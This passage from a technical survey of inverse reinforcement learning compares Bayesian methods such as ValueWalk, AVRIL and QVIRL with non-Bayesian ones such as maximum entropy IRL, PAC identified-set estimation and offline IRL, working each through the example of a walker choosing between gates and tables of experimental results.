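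Someone who only wants to act on the expert's behalf doesn't need the whole posterior. The total reward of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so averaging that total over the posterior gives the same result as calculating it with the posterior's mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one optimal for this mean reward function. The rest of the distribution matters to an observer who wants to avoid bad outcomes or decide what to ask the expert next.

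### Starting from Q-values

Planning is expensive in one direction only. To get from rewards to Q-values, a program has to find the best way to act in the whole environment. To get from Q-values to rewards, it only has to look one step ahead:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If an action is worth 10 in total, the best action in the next state is also worth 10, and γ is 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

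*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut in an MCMC method called ValueWalk. ValueWalk samples Q-values instead of rewards, calculates the likelihood directly from them, and computes the rewards only to apply the prior. Because these steps are simple, it can also calculate in which direction the posterior increases, and so take longer steps in better directions than a random walk. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk in environments with a finite number of states and was the first MCMC method for continuous ones. But all MCMC methods become slow when there are many unknowns.

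Variational methods use optimisation instead of a random walk. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and a program adjusts their parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. This is usually much faster, but the approximation will be poor if no distribution in the family is close to the posterior.

Chan and van der Schaar published AVRIL, the first variational method for Bayesian IRL, in 2021. It trains one neural network to give a mean and variance for each reward, and another to give a single estimate of each Q-value. A penalty keeps the two roughly consistent. Since only a narrow range of rewards is compatible with any one set of Q-values, AVRIL tends to underestimate the uncertainty in the rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AVRIL on a board of nine squares and found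 that its output depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. At a weight of 0.1, AVRIL more or less returned the prior, while at 0.5 it gave eight of the nine rewards almost no variance.

### Q-based variational inference

QVIRL models uncertainty about the Q-values and derives uncertainty about the rewards from it. For any state and action, a neural network produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, and a list of numbers that the method uses to calculate how strongly different Q-values are correlated. Together these define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values. The correlations matter because behaviour reveals only differences between Q-values, so an observer can be sure of a difference while unsure of both values.

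QVIRL then uses the one-step formula above to turn this distribution into one over rewards. The formula includes the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, which is not Gaussian even though each Q-value is. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a method from 1961 that compares the actions one at a time and, after each comparison, replaces the maximum so far with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The resulting distribution over rewards is also Gaussian, which makes it easy to compare with a Gaussian prior.

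The likelihood also has to take the uncertainty into account. For two actions a and b, QVIRL uses the approximation

P(a) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where m is the mean of the difference between their Q-values and v is its variance. With no uncertainty, this is the ordinary softmax formula, which gives 0.9 for the walker's right gate. If the observer were unsure how much better that gate is, with a variance of 1, the probability would fall to about 0.8.

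Finally, the program adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −log(probability of the demonstrations) + KL(distribution over rewards, prior)

The first term measures how well the inferred distribution fits the behaviour, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much that distribution differs from the prior. The program never solves a planning problem. In continuous environments, it can't evaluate the second term everywhere, so it uses a sample of states and needs an extra weight to balance the two terms. Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL for depending on a weight that is hard to choose, but QVIRL fully avoids this problem only in small environments, where the program can go through every state.

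The first experiment tested whether QVIRL finds the right posterior. It used 100 random boards of 8 × 8 squares and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps. On boards this small, ValueWalk can draw thousands of samples from the true posterior, so it served as the reference. In the table below, returns are measured under the true rewards, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible policy. The last two rows use the same scale but give the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in ValueWalk's posterior.

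| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% credible intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% credible intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of the risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |
| Worst-case return of the policy for the mean reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
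| Worst-case return of the risk-averse policy | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's credible intervals are about as reliable as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's exclude almost half of the true rewards. This is good evidence that QVIRL computes the posterior accurately. It is weaker evidence that the intervals would be reliable in practice, because the experimenters used the distribution that generated the rewards as the prior and gave the methods the expert's true β, neither of which an observer of a real person knows.

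The risk-averse policies did less well. They maximise the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in each method's own posterior (the conditional value at risk). For QVIRL, this raised the worst-case return by only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either figure, and lowered the return under the true rewards by about 4 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. ValueWalk gained about 2 points in the worst case, also within the margin of error. AVRIL gained 100 points, but only because its ordinary policy was worse than acting at random.

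In the same test, the policy that is optimal under the true rewards had a worst-case return of −4.1, far below QVIRL's. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the posterior allows for the others being harmful. The optimal policy crosses them anyway, which is right given the true rewards but would look reckless to someone who had only the demonstrations.

The other tests used environments too large for MCMC. In a simulated moon landing and a simulated motorway, QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, although they caught up when given more. On two Atari games, it learned from the raw pixels of 20 recorded games, which according to Bajgar and colleagues no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong non-Bayesian method that returns a single estimate of the Q-values,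 scored 20.0 and 740. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn. QVIRL also predicted the expert's moves in unseen games much better. However, there is no reference posterior for Atari, so nobody knows whether QVIRL's uncertainty about the rewards is accurate there.

The last experiment let the program choose the state where the expert's next demonstration would start. On the small boards, QVIRL chose the state expected to be most informative about the rewards and learned almost as fast as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. In the moon landing task, QVIRL's choices were much better than random ones. Good choices require a realistic estimate of what is still unknown, so this experiment is a more practical test of the posterior than the Pong scores.

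### Bayesian inverse planning and human judgement

Baker and colleagues, the psychologists who compared such posteriors with human judgements, call their approach Bayesian inverse planning. In their mazes, every move carried a penalty until the agent reached its goal. The mazes were only 17 squares wide, so the program could solve the planning problem for every possible goal.

The psychologists compared four versions of the model. The first assumes one fixed goal. The second allows the goal to change after any move, and the third allows one subgoal on the way to the final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the direction of the latest move.

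In the first experiment, participants judged the agent's goal partway through each path. Every maze had a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. If the agent walked around a wall that had a gap, participants concluded early on that it was not heading for the goal behind the gap, since it could have taken the shortcut. If the wall was solid, they could infer much less from the same path. In the second experiment, 16 new participants saw a whole path and then rated the agent's likely goals at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched several paths by the same agent and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

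| Model | Correlation, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment matched people's judgements very closely. But in the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model (correlations of 0.96 and 0.97), and all four models gave similar answers for most paths. The rule of thumb failed mainly where the latest move fit two goals and only the earlier part of the path distinguished them. Participants used that earlier part, as the Bayesian models do.

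The third experiment gives stronger support to the Bayesian account. A subgoal can explain any detour, so inference based only on fit would posit a subgoal for every detour. Bayes' rule counteracts this, because a model with many possible subgoals must divide its prior probability among them. A subgoal becomes probable only if the detour is too long to be an accident, or if the agent passes through the same spot from several starting points. Participants' predictions followed the same pattern.

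No single model was best throughout. The experimenters fitted the models' settings separately for each experiment, and the best-fitting probability of a goal change after each move was 25% in the first and 65% in the second. They tested the models on data left out of the fitting and found that this flexibility did not explain the close fit. They also averaged the participants' ratings before comparing them with the models, so the correlations describe the group, and individual participants may have reasoned quite differently.

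### Agents that plan badly

In the noisily rational model, the agent knows the best plan but sometimes fails to follow it, and each mistake is independent of the others. Real agents often make a bad plan and carry it out faithfully. Suppose a walker takes ten steps down a path that turns out to be closed. If each wrong step has a probability of 0.1, the model assigns all ten a probability of one in ten billion, and the observer will conclude that the walker wanted something else, even though a single failure to think ahead explains the steps much better.

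*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models the agent's limitation as a limit on its planning. In this model, the agent searches for a plan until it has examined a randomly chosen number of states, tending to favour states that seem close to the goal. It then follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

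The observer's program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, the program multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis. It extends a plan only if the agent has reached the end of it or departed from it. Occasionally, the program drops hypotheses with very low weights and duplicates others. It also proposes new plans for the points where the old ones went wrong, and brings back discarded goals that the agent now seems to be approaching. The weights of the hypotheses for a goal add up to an estimate of that goal's posterior probability.

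This takes less computation than PolicyWalk because the program never needs a complete policy for any goal. It only plans about as far ahead as it assumes the agent does. One of the test puzzles has gems behind locked doors. In one example, the agent uses its only key on the nearest door and gets closer to the blue gem, but can no longer reach it. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Methods that assume the agent's goal is always achievable can't make this inference, because the agent can't reach the blue gem after its mistake.

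Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a Bayesian IRL baseline across a range of puzzles, often with orders of magnitude less computation. The improvement depends on a more detailed model of how the agent thinks, including its search method and how persistent it is. If these details are wrong, the method may misclassify a deliberate detour as poor planning, or the reverse.

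### Where priors come from

All these methods need a prior, and the most common choice is a uniform one. A uniform prior depends on how the observer describes the goals, so it is less neutral than it seems. If the walker's park and lake count as separate goals with a prior of 0.25 each, the posterior probability is 0.547 that the walker is going north and 0.422 that the walker is going to the bakery. If they count as a single north goal and each of the three goals gets a prior of one third, the same behaviour gives 0.377 for north and 0.581 for the bakery.

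For reward functions, a uniform prior also needs a limit on how large the rewards can be. Ramachandran and Amir suggest alternatives that assume some form of simplicity. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits environments where most states have negligible rewards. For an agent trying to reach a few particular places, they recommend a prior with peaks at the low and high ends, since most states then have low rewards and a few have high ones. For adventure games, they used a prior that relates the rewards of similar situations, such as two in which the player has the treasure and only the state of a door's lock differs.

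Researchers do not always examine their choice of prior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) samples from a posterior to bound how badly a policy might perform, but uses only a uniform prior and leaves the effect of others to future work. For a simulated moon landing, Bajgar and colleagues set the initial spread of QVIRL's prior to roughly match the size of the environment's rewards, then let the program adjust it during training. Matching the rewards is easy in a simulation whose designers wrote the reward function, but someone inferring what a patient or a driver cares about has no known reward scale to match.

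A prior can also come from data about other people. If 576 out of 1,000 earlier walkers went to the park, 0.576 is a sensible prior probability that the next one will. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Spotify, which predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of other listeners. This approach works less well for values that depend on a person's particular circumstances, and it can't work for events that have never happened, since there is no data on how anyone feels about them.

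He proposes using the relations between a person's values instead. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never seen this person react to one, because the stranger presumably values their health and a scorpion threatens it. In his scheme, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to someone, and that they believe a vaccination lowers their chance of getting it from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 15 to them, even if they get nothing else out of it. An observer who knows how someone feels about illness can therefore infer how they feel about vaccination, and an observer who sees them get vaccinated can infer how they feel about illness.

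According to de Font-Reaulx, inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss these relations and might conclude that the person enjoys being vaccinated. He is right if the model of the environment leaves out the flu. If the model includes it, Q-values already separate what the person values for itself from what they value as a means, which is why an observer of the walker does not conclude that the walker likes gates. His proposal would add most for outcomes outside the model, where it could supply a prior that neither behaviour nor population data can. However, he gives a formula but no experiments, and the method requires knowing what the person believes as well as what they value. Someone might also get vaccinated because an employer insists on it.

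### The objection that the prior decides the answer

Critics object that a method is of little use if two people can apply it correctly to the same record and reach different conclusions, as the walker's observers did when one favoured the bakery and the other the park. The problem is more serious with reward functions, because the demonstrations may provide almost no information about large parts of the environment. On QVIRL's test boards, at least 39 of the 64 squares never appeared in a demonstration, and for many of them the posterior must have stayed close to the prior.

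Bayesians reply that the dependence on the prior is visible, since the prior is written down and anyone can change it and repeat the calculation. For the walker, the park is more probable than the bakery if its prior is more than 0.125 / 0.081 ≈ 1.54 times as high, and readers can decide whether they think it should be. They can also calculate how much more data would outweigh a given prior. If the walker continued to go north twice for every time south, even the observer who started out favouring the park by 5.76 to 1 would favour the bakery after 15 mornings. Non-Bayesian methods can contain similar assumptions in a less visible form, such as the penalty on large rewards in Ng and Russell's algorithm.

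Observers can also test a prior against behaviour. The total they divide by in the last step is the probability of the record under that prior. It was 0.074 for the uniform prior and 0.0638 for the informed one, so the three mornings favour the uniform prior by a factor of 1.16, which is hardly any evidence. Records of many different walkers could produce a clear result, because the factors multiply. Baker and colleagues similarly tested which prior over goals best matched people's judgements.

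This reply is weaker in practice for large problems, because there are infinitely many priors over reward functions and trying each one may mean repeating a long calculation. Some parts of a prior are also impossible to test with the available data. For example, the informed observer thinks the park is 24 times as probable as the lake, both before and after seeing the walker. Any other way of dividing the 0.6 between them would have made the record equally probable, no matter how many mornings were spent watching the gates. Testing that part of the prior would require following the walkers through the North gate.

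## Estimating goals without a prior

An observer without a prior does not have to divide probability between the park and the lake, but still needs a way to deal with the many goals that fit the same behaviour. Early non-Bayesian methods either used a rule to pick one reward function or looked for a policy that would do well whichever reward function was true. More recently, learning theorists have tried to estimate the whole identified set and limit the error in their estimate.

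### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's algorithm starts from a simple condition. A policy is optimal under a reward function if, in every state, no other action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes. When the policy is fixed, its Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. Among the reward functions that satisfy them, the algorithm picks the one that maximises

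Σ [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over the states, and λ sets the penalty on large rewards. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely.

Suppose the walker goes north every morning, each gate's reward must lie between −1 and 1, and only that day's walk counts. With λ = 0.5, the programme gives the North gate a reward of 1 and the South gate −1. With λ = 1.5, it gives both gates 0. The walker's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer's choice of λ determines whether the programme infers a strong preference for the North gate or no preference.

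The algorithm guarantees only that the observed policy is optimal under the reward function it returns. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out that a rule like this changes the problem from finding the expert's reward function to finding one that makes the observed policy optimal and also satisfies the rule.

### Matching or beating the expert

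Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to perform as well as the expert without necessarily finding the expert's reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, with unknown weights. The learner looks for a policy with nearly the same expected total of each feature as the expert's. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, state the condition as

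|expert's expected total of feature i − learner's expected total of feature i| ≤ ε, for every i

The total reward is the sum of these feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. The learner's total reward is therefore within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values add up to 1. This guarantee about the learner's performance needs no prior, but it doesn't identify the goal.

The method also gives little information about what the expert will do next. The walker went north on two mornings out of three. A learner who goes north with probability 2/3 each morning matches this average, but so does one who chooses a gate on the first day, North with probability 2/3, and uses it every morning after that. Gaurav and Ziebart point out that many mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals, which makes the method less useful for prediction.

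Syed and Schapire (2007) treated the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the feature weights that make the learner look worst compared with the expert. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the observer must know which features are desirable, but not how much each one matters. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature on which the learner does worst relative to the expert, so the learner tries to make its smallest advantage over the expert on any feature as large as possible (Choi and Kim, *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

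The learner could always copy the expert and score 0, so the best policy in this game never does worse than the expert, apart from errors in estimating the expert's feature totals. It can also do better. Suppose routes are scored for quietness and speed, and the expert averages 0.5 for quietness and 0.4 for speed. A learner who finds a route scoring 0.6 on both will beat the expert by at least 0.1 for any permitted weights, but a learner who only matched feature totals would ignore this route.

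### Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) dealt with the many matching mixtures by choosing the least committal probabilities that reproduce the expert's feature totals. In this maximum entropy model, the probability of a path depends on its total reward:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. To fit the weights, a program compares the expert's feature totals with the model's predictions and raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely. The weights that make the totals match also make the recorded paths most probable, so maximum entropy IRL is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. It returns one set of weights and a probability for every path.

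The model matches the walker's record when it gives North a probability of 2/3, which requires the North gate to be worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than the South gate. Maximum likelihood applied to the noisily rational model gives the same answer after a change of scale. With β ≈ 2.2, as before, the North gate is worth 0.32 more than the South gate, compared with 1 more for a walker who wants the park. Under this estimate, the probability of North, North, South is 0.148.

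An observer who allows only the four listed goals can't choose this mild preference, so the best fit is again the bakery, with a likelihood of 0.125. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore either a slight preference for north or indifference, depending on which goals the observer allows. The estimate approaches the best-fitting goal as the data grow, but a single estimate doesn't show how far off it might be after three mornings.

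### Sets with a guarantee

A confidence set shows this uncertainty without a prior. For three mornings of data, one such set always includes the bakery. It also includes the park and the lake if the walker went north at least twice, and the station otherwise. Before the walks are observed, the set has a 97.2% chance of containing the true goal if that goal is the park, the lake or the station, and a 100% chance if it is the bakery. After North, North, South, the set contains the park, the lake and the bakery.

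The informed Bayesian observer's smallest 95% credible set for the same record contains the park, the bakery and the station. It leaves out the lake because the lake's prior was only 0.024, although the lake explains the walker's behaviour exactly as well as the park does. If the walker is going to the lake, this observer's credible sets contain it only when all three mornings are North, which happens 72.9% of the time. The credible set makes good use of the prior if few people visit the lake. The confidence set keeps its coverage even when the walker is going to the lake, but it never rules out the bakery.

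For reward functions, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a guarantee for an estimate of the whole identified set. They assume an optimal expert and rewards between −1 and 1. Two reward functions are as far apart as their largest difference for any state, action and time. To compare two sets, they use the Hausdorff distance:

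H(𝓡, 𝓡̂) = max { sup over r in 𝓡 of d(r, 𝓡̂), sup over r̂ in 𝓡̂ of d(r̂, 𝓡) }

Here 𝓡 is the true set, 𝓡̂ is the estimate, and d(r, 𝓡̂) is the distance from r to the closest reward function in 𝓡̂. A small Hausdorff distance means that every reward function in either set has a close neighbour in the other. An algorithm has the PAC guarantee if

P(H(𝓡, 𝓡̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every environment and expert policy. Someone who then picks the wrong member of the set could still be far from the expert's true reward function, since the guarantee applies only to the set.

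If a walker always goes north, the identified set contains every pair of rewards in which North is worth at least as much as South. If the walker sometimes goes south, both gates must be equally good, because an optimal agent takes only the best actions. The Hausdorff distance between these two sets is 1, since the pair (1, −1) is in the larger set and the closest pair with equal rewards is (0, 0). Metelli and colleagues note that the set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not on their exact probabilities, so it makes no difference how often the walker goes south. The set is therefore very sensitive to mistakes, which the noisily rational model tolerates.

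### How many samples the set requires

Metelli and colleagues let the observer sample what happens after any action in any state. Their main bound assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it counts only the samples needed to learn how the environment works. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number needed in the worst case is of the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

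If the environment behaves the same way at every step, H³ becomes H². The S inside the brackets appears because the estimate must be good for every reward function at once, including ones that depend heavily on rarely visited states. When S is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the number of samples.

They prove that no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case, and that a simple one, which samples every state and action equally often, matches it up to constant and logarithmic factors. These factors are large. For a board of 64 squares with four actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.03 and rules that don't change over time, the lower bound is about 105,000 samples, while the proven upper bound is in the tens of billions. The theory describes well how the difficulty grows, but it is a poor guide to how much data a particular problem needs.

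The proof relies on a small error about the environment causing only a small error in the set. This can fail when the observer adds common restrictions on the rewards. For example, suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert picks an action that leads to the park slightly more often than the alternative. If the observer's estimates reverse this difference, the expert will appear to avoid the park. Requiring a minimum margin, in the spirit of Ng and Russell, can cause a worse failure. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which a small error about the environment leaves the estimated set empty.

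### Large state spaces

Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle huge environments if both the rewards and the effects of actions are weighted sums of a modest number of known features. Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that this structure isn't enough to learn the identified set in such environments. Even if the observer can ask what the expert would do in any state, the number of questions must grow with the number of states.

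*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) explains why with a small example. In terms of the walker, there are a million kinds of morning, differing in weather, season and day of the week. The North gate has the same reward θ on all of them, and the South gate has a reward of 0. If the walker goes north on every kind of morning, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the walker goes south on even one kind, θ must be exactly 0. An observer who has seen the walker go north on 999,999 kinds still doesn't know which of these cases holds.

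This difficulty comes from assuming a perfect expert. Lazzati and colleagues prove a similar result for experts who may lose some reward, but the example is much less worrying in that case. Suppose the walker may lose up to 0.1 per morning on average and all kinds of morning are equally common. If the walker always goes north, θ can be anywhere from −0.1 to 1. If the walker goes south on one kind of morning in a million, the lower limit changes by about one ten-millionth and the upper limit stays the same. The two sets still differ, so an observer who wants unlimited accuracy must check every kind of morning. An observer who accepts an error of 0.01 can ignore the difference, and the example doesn't show that this observer's task is infeasible.

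Lazzati and colleagues also show that, if the observer already knows the expert's policy, the number of samples needed can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. The identified set still contains infinitely many reward functions, so a program cannot list them all and can only describe the set or test whether a given reward function belongs to it.

### What recorded data cannot support

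Most observers have only a fixed set of recordings and can't question the expert or experiment with the environment. The recordings may never show what happens after some actions. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that such an observer generally can't learn the identified set, even with unlimited recordings. An observer who has never seen what an action leads to can't know whether the expert avoids it because the result is bad.

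They propose two sets that an observer can learn. The inner set contains the reward functions that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the recordings. The outer set contains those that make the expert optimal in at least one such environment. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets cautiously, so that

P(inner estimate ⊆ identified set ⊆ outer estimate) ≥ 1 − δ

It does this by considering every environment close enough to the recordings, then removing doubtful reward functions from the inner estimate and adding them to the outer one. Any proposed reward function is then classed as almost certainly compatible with the expert's behaviour, almost certainly incompatible, or undecided. PIRLO can therefore check the output of other IRL algorithms, and Lazzati and colleagues tried it on recordings of motorway driving.

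If the recordings contain only the expert's own actions, every reward function in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This excludes any explanation in which the expert gives up immediate reward for something better later. For example, suppose a commuter walks past a café every morning to catch a train. The natural explanation is that stopping would be pleasant but would mean missing the train. An observer who has never seen anyone stop can't confirm this, because the recordings are also consistent with an environment in which the commuter could stop and still catch the train. The explanation is therefore in the outer set but not the inner one. Recordings of other people who stopped and missed the train could add it to the inner set.

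This limits one of the main advantages of inferring goals over copying behaviour, which is that a goal can explain why an agent gives up something now for something better later. A Bayesian observer of the same commuter could reach the natural explanation, but only by using prior beliefs about trains and cafés.

### Scoring reward functions

The identified set divides reward functions into those that make the expert exactly optimal and all others. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Neither belongs to the identified set, but the one that values the muffin almost as highly as the cake is clearly less wrong. They therefore give each reward function a score:

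score(r) = best possible total reward under r − expert's total reward under r

The muffin's scores are 0.01 and 1, and a lower score means a better fit. The identified set consists of the reward functions with a score of 0. If the observer expects the expert's loss to be between L and U, the score is instead the distance between the loss and that range.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without a reward function, collecting enough data to estimate the best possible total reward under any reward function it is given later. To score a reward function, it subtracts the average total reward in the expert's recordings from this estimate, and it accepts the function if the score is below a chosen threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its estimated scores are within ε of the true ones, so it can misjudge only reward functions whose true scores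 are within ε of the threshold.

The amount of exploration can now depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. For example, if the walker with a million kinds of morning goes south on only one of them, the average loss under any θ between 0 and 1 is at most one millionth. The observer doesn't need to find that morning because it barely changes the score.

For the original walker, who went north, north and south, a reward of 1 for the right gate gives the park a score of 0.33 per morning, the station 0.67 and the bakery 0. If the observer accepts losses of up to 0.1, these fall to 0.23, 0.57 and 0. The bakery again has the best score, but only because its reward function treats all actions equally, which always gives a score of 0, whatever the expert does. Dividing all the park's rewards by 100 would reduce its score from 0.33 to 0.0033 without making it a better explanation.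 The scores can expose reward functions under which the expert did badly, but a low score is weak evidence that a reward function is right. The framework allows observers to reduce this problem by testing only reward functions they already consider plausible, but that brings back some of the prior knowledge these methods are meant to avoid.

### Training a model to name the goal

Many systems that predict people's goals combine the two approaches. Their designers fit a reward function by maximum likelihood to earlier paths with known goals, then apply Bayes' rule to infer the goal of a new path. Gaurav and Ziebart argue that this training has the wrong objective, because it maximizes the probability of the recorded paths rather than the probability of the correct goal. For example, a model might fit paths better by describing how people speed up and slow down, but this doesn't help infer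 the goal if they do it in the same way for every goal.

They keep the maximum entropy model but adjust its weights to maximise the probability of the true goal after only part of a path. The direction of each adjustment is

∇ log P(g | path) = ∇ log P(path | g) − Σ P(g′ | path) ∇ log P(path | g′)

where ∇ gives the direction in which the weights should change, g is the true goal and the sum runs over all possible goals. The program makes the path more probable under the true goal and less probable under wrong goals, especially those that the model currently favours. Once the model is certain of the true goal, the adjustment is zero. Unlike ordinary path training, this can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Gaurav and Ziebart start from the weights found by path training, and other starting points led to very similar results.

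They tested the method on two sets of movements. In the first, 18 people controlled a robot's arm and reached for hanging balls, producing 1,080 movements. The second was a public collection of 120 videos of everyday activities, such as making cereal. They split these activities into smaller actions, such as reaching and pouring. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the model was given part of the movement.

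| Task and method | 20% seen | 40% seen | 60% seen | 80% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, nearest ball | 21.4 | 28.6 | 58.6 | 100 |
| Reaching, trained on paths | 28.6 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Reaching, trained on goals | 28.6 | 35.7 | 92.8 | 100 |
| Activities, trained on paths | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Activities, trained on goals | 81.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 100 |

Goal training helped most in the middle of a reaching movement. It made no difference at the start, when the arm could be reaching for any of several balls, or near the end, when the nearest ball is always the right one. In the activity videos, goal training improved accuracy throughout, but its recall averaged over the categories was lower than path training's until 80% of the way through the movement. At 40%, average recall was 81.0% with goal training and 91.4% with path training. So the goal-trained model was right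 more often overall but probably did worse on some less common categories.

The gain in the reaching task may also be less certain than it looks. Nearly all the accuracies below 100% are multiples of 1/14, which would be unlikely if the test had covered most of the 1,080 movements. If there were only 14 test cases, the difference at 60% would be between 13 correct predictions and 9.

Gaurav and Ziebart's method still uses Bayes' rule to make its predictions, with a prior that favours nearby goals. The training is non-Bayesian because it adjusts the likelihood to identify goals well instead of to describe behaviour well. If the likelihood were exactly right, Bayes' rule would already give the correct probabilities, so this training could not improve them. It can help when the likelihood is wrong or there is too little data to estimate it well.

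### Are these methods Bayesian in disguise?

Choi and Kim argue that most earlier IRL algorithms find the peak of a Bayesian posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Each algorithm maximises some measure f of how well a reward function fits the data, sometimes with a penalty on certain reward functions. They turn the measure into a likelihood and the penalty into a prior:

P(reward | data) ∝ exp(β f(data, reward)) × P(reward)

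The reward function with the best score is then also the most probable one. Choi and Kim prove this for five algorithms.

| Algorithm | Measure of fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, using sampled paths | Expert's total reward minus the best possible total | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same difference, or its square as a penalty | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's | Learner's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
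| Policy matching | Squared difference between predicted and observed action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the recorded paths | Uniform |

The translation is natural for maximum entropy IRL, which already has a likelihood, but most of the other measures are not probabilities of behaviour. For each goal, a true likelihood must add up to 1 over all possible records, and exp(βf) generally does not. Under Ng and Russell's measure, the walker's record of North, North, South loses 1 if the goal is the park and 0 if it is the bakery. With β ≈ 2.2, exp(βf) is 9 times as high for the bakery as for the park, but the true likelihood is only 1.54 times as high. If the walker went north 99 times and south once, Ng and Russell's measure would still favour the bakery, while the true likelihood would overwhelmingly favour the park. A Bayesian who used this measure as a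 likelihood would be reasoning badly, so the translation doesn't justify the original algorithm.

The peak also leaves out most of what a posterior contains. With the uniform prior on the walker's four goals, the posterior peaks at the bakery, but that alone doesn't show that the walker is more likely than not to be going north.

Choi and Kim prefer the posterior's peak to its mean because reward functions that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour also affect the mean. They give an example with five states in a row, where the true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action usually moves right, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert tries to move right from every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, an agent that follows the posterior mean chooses to stay at the left end when it starts there, while one that follows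 the peak acts like the expert.

Choi and Kim's example is compatible with Ramachandran and Amir's result that the policy optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss, because the two use different standards. Ramachandran and Amir average over everything the posterior allows, including the possibility that the expert made mistakes, whereas the expert in Choi and Kim's example makes none. The policy based on the peak also did better in Choi and Kim's experiments. On boards of 24 × 24 squares divided into 36 regions, with the same likelihood and the correct prior, it lost 0.16 compared with the expert, while the policy based on the mean lost 2.21. With 144 regions, the losses were 0.45 and 0.54. Some of the difference may come from computation, because Choi and Kim had to estimate the mean by sampling but could search for the peak directly.

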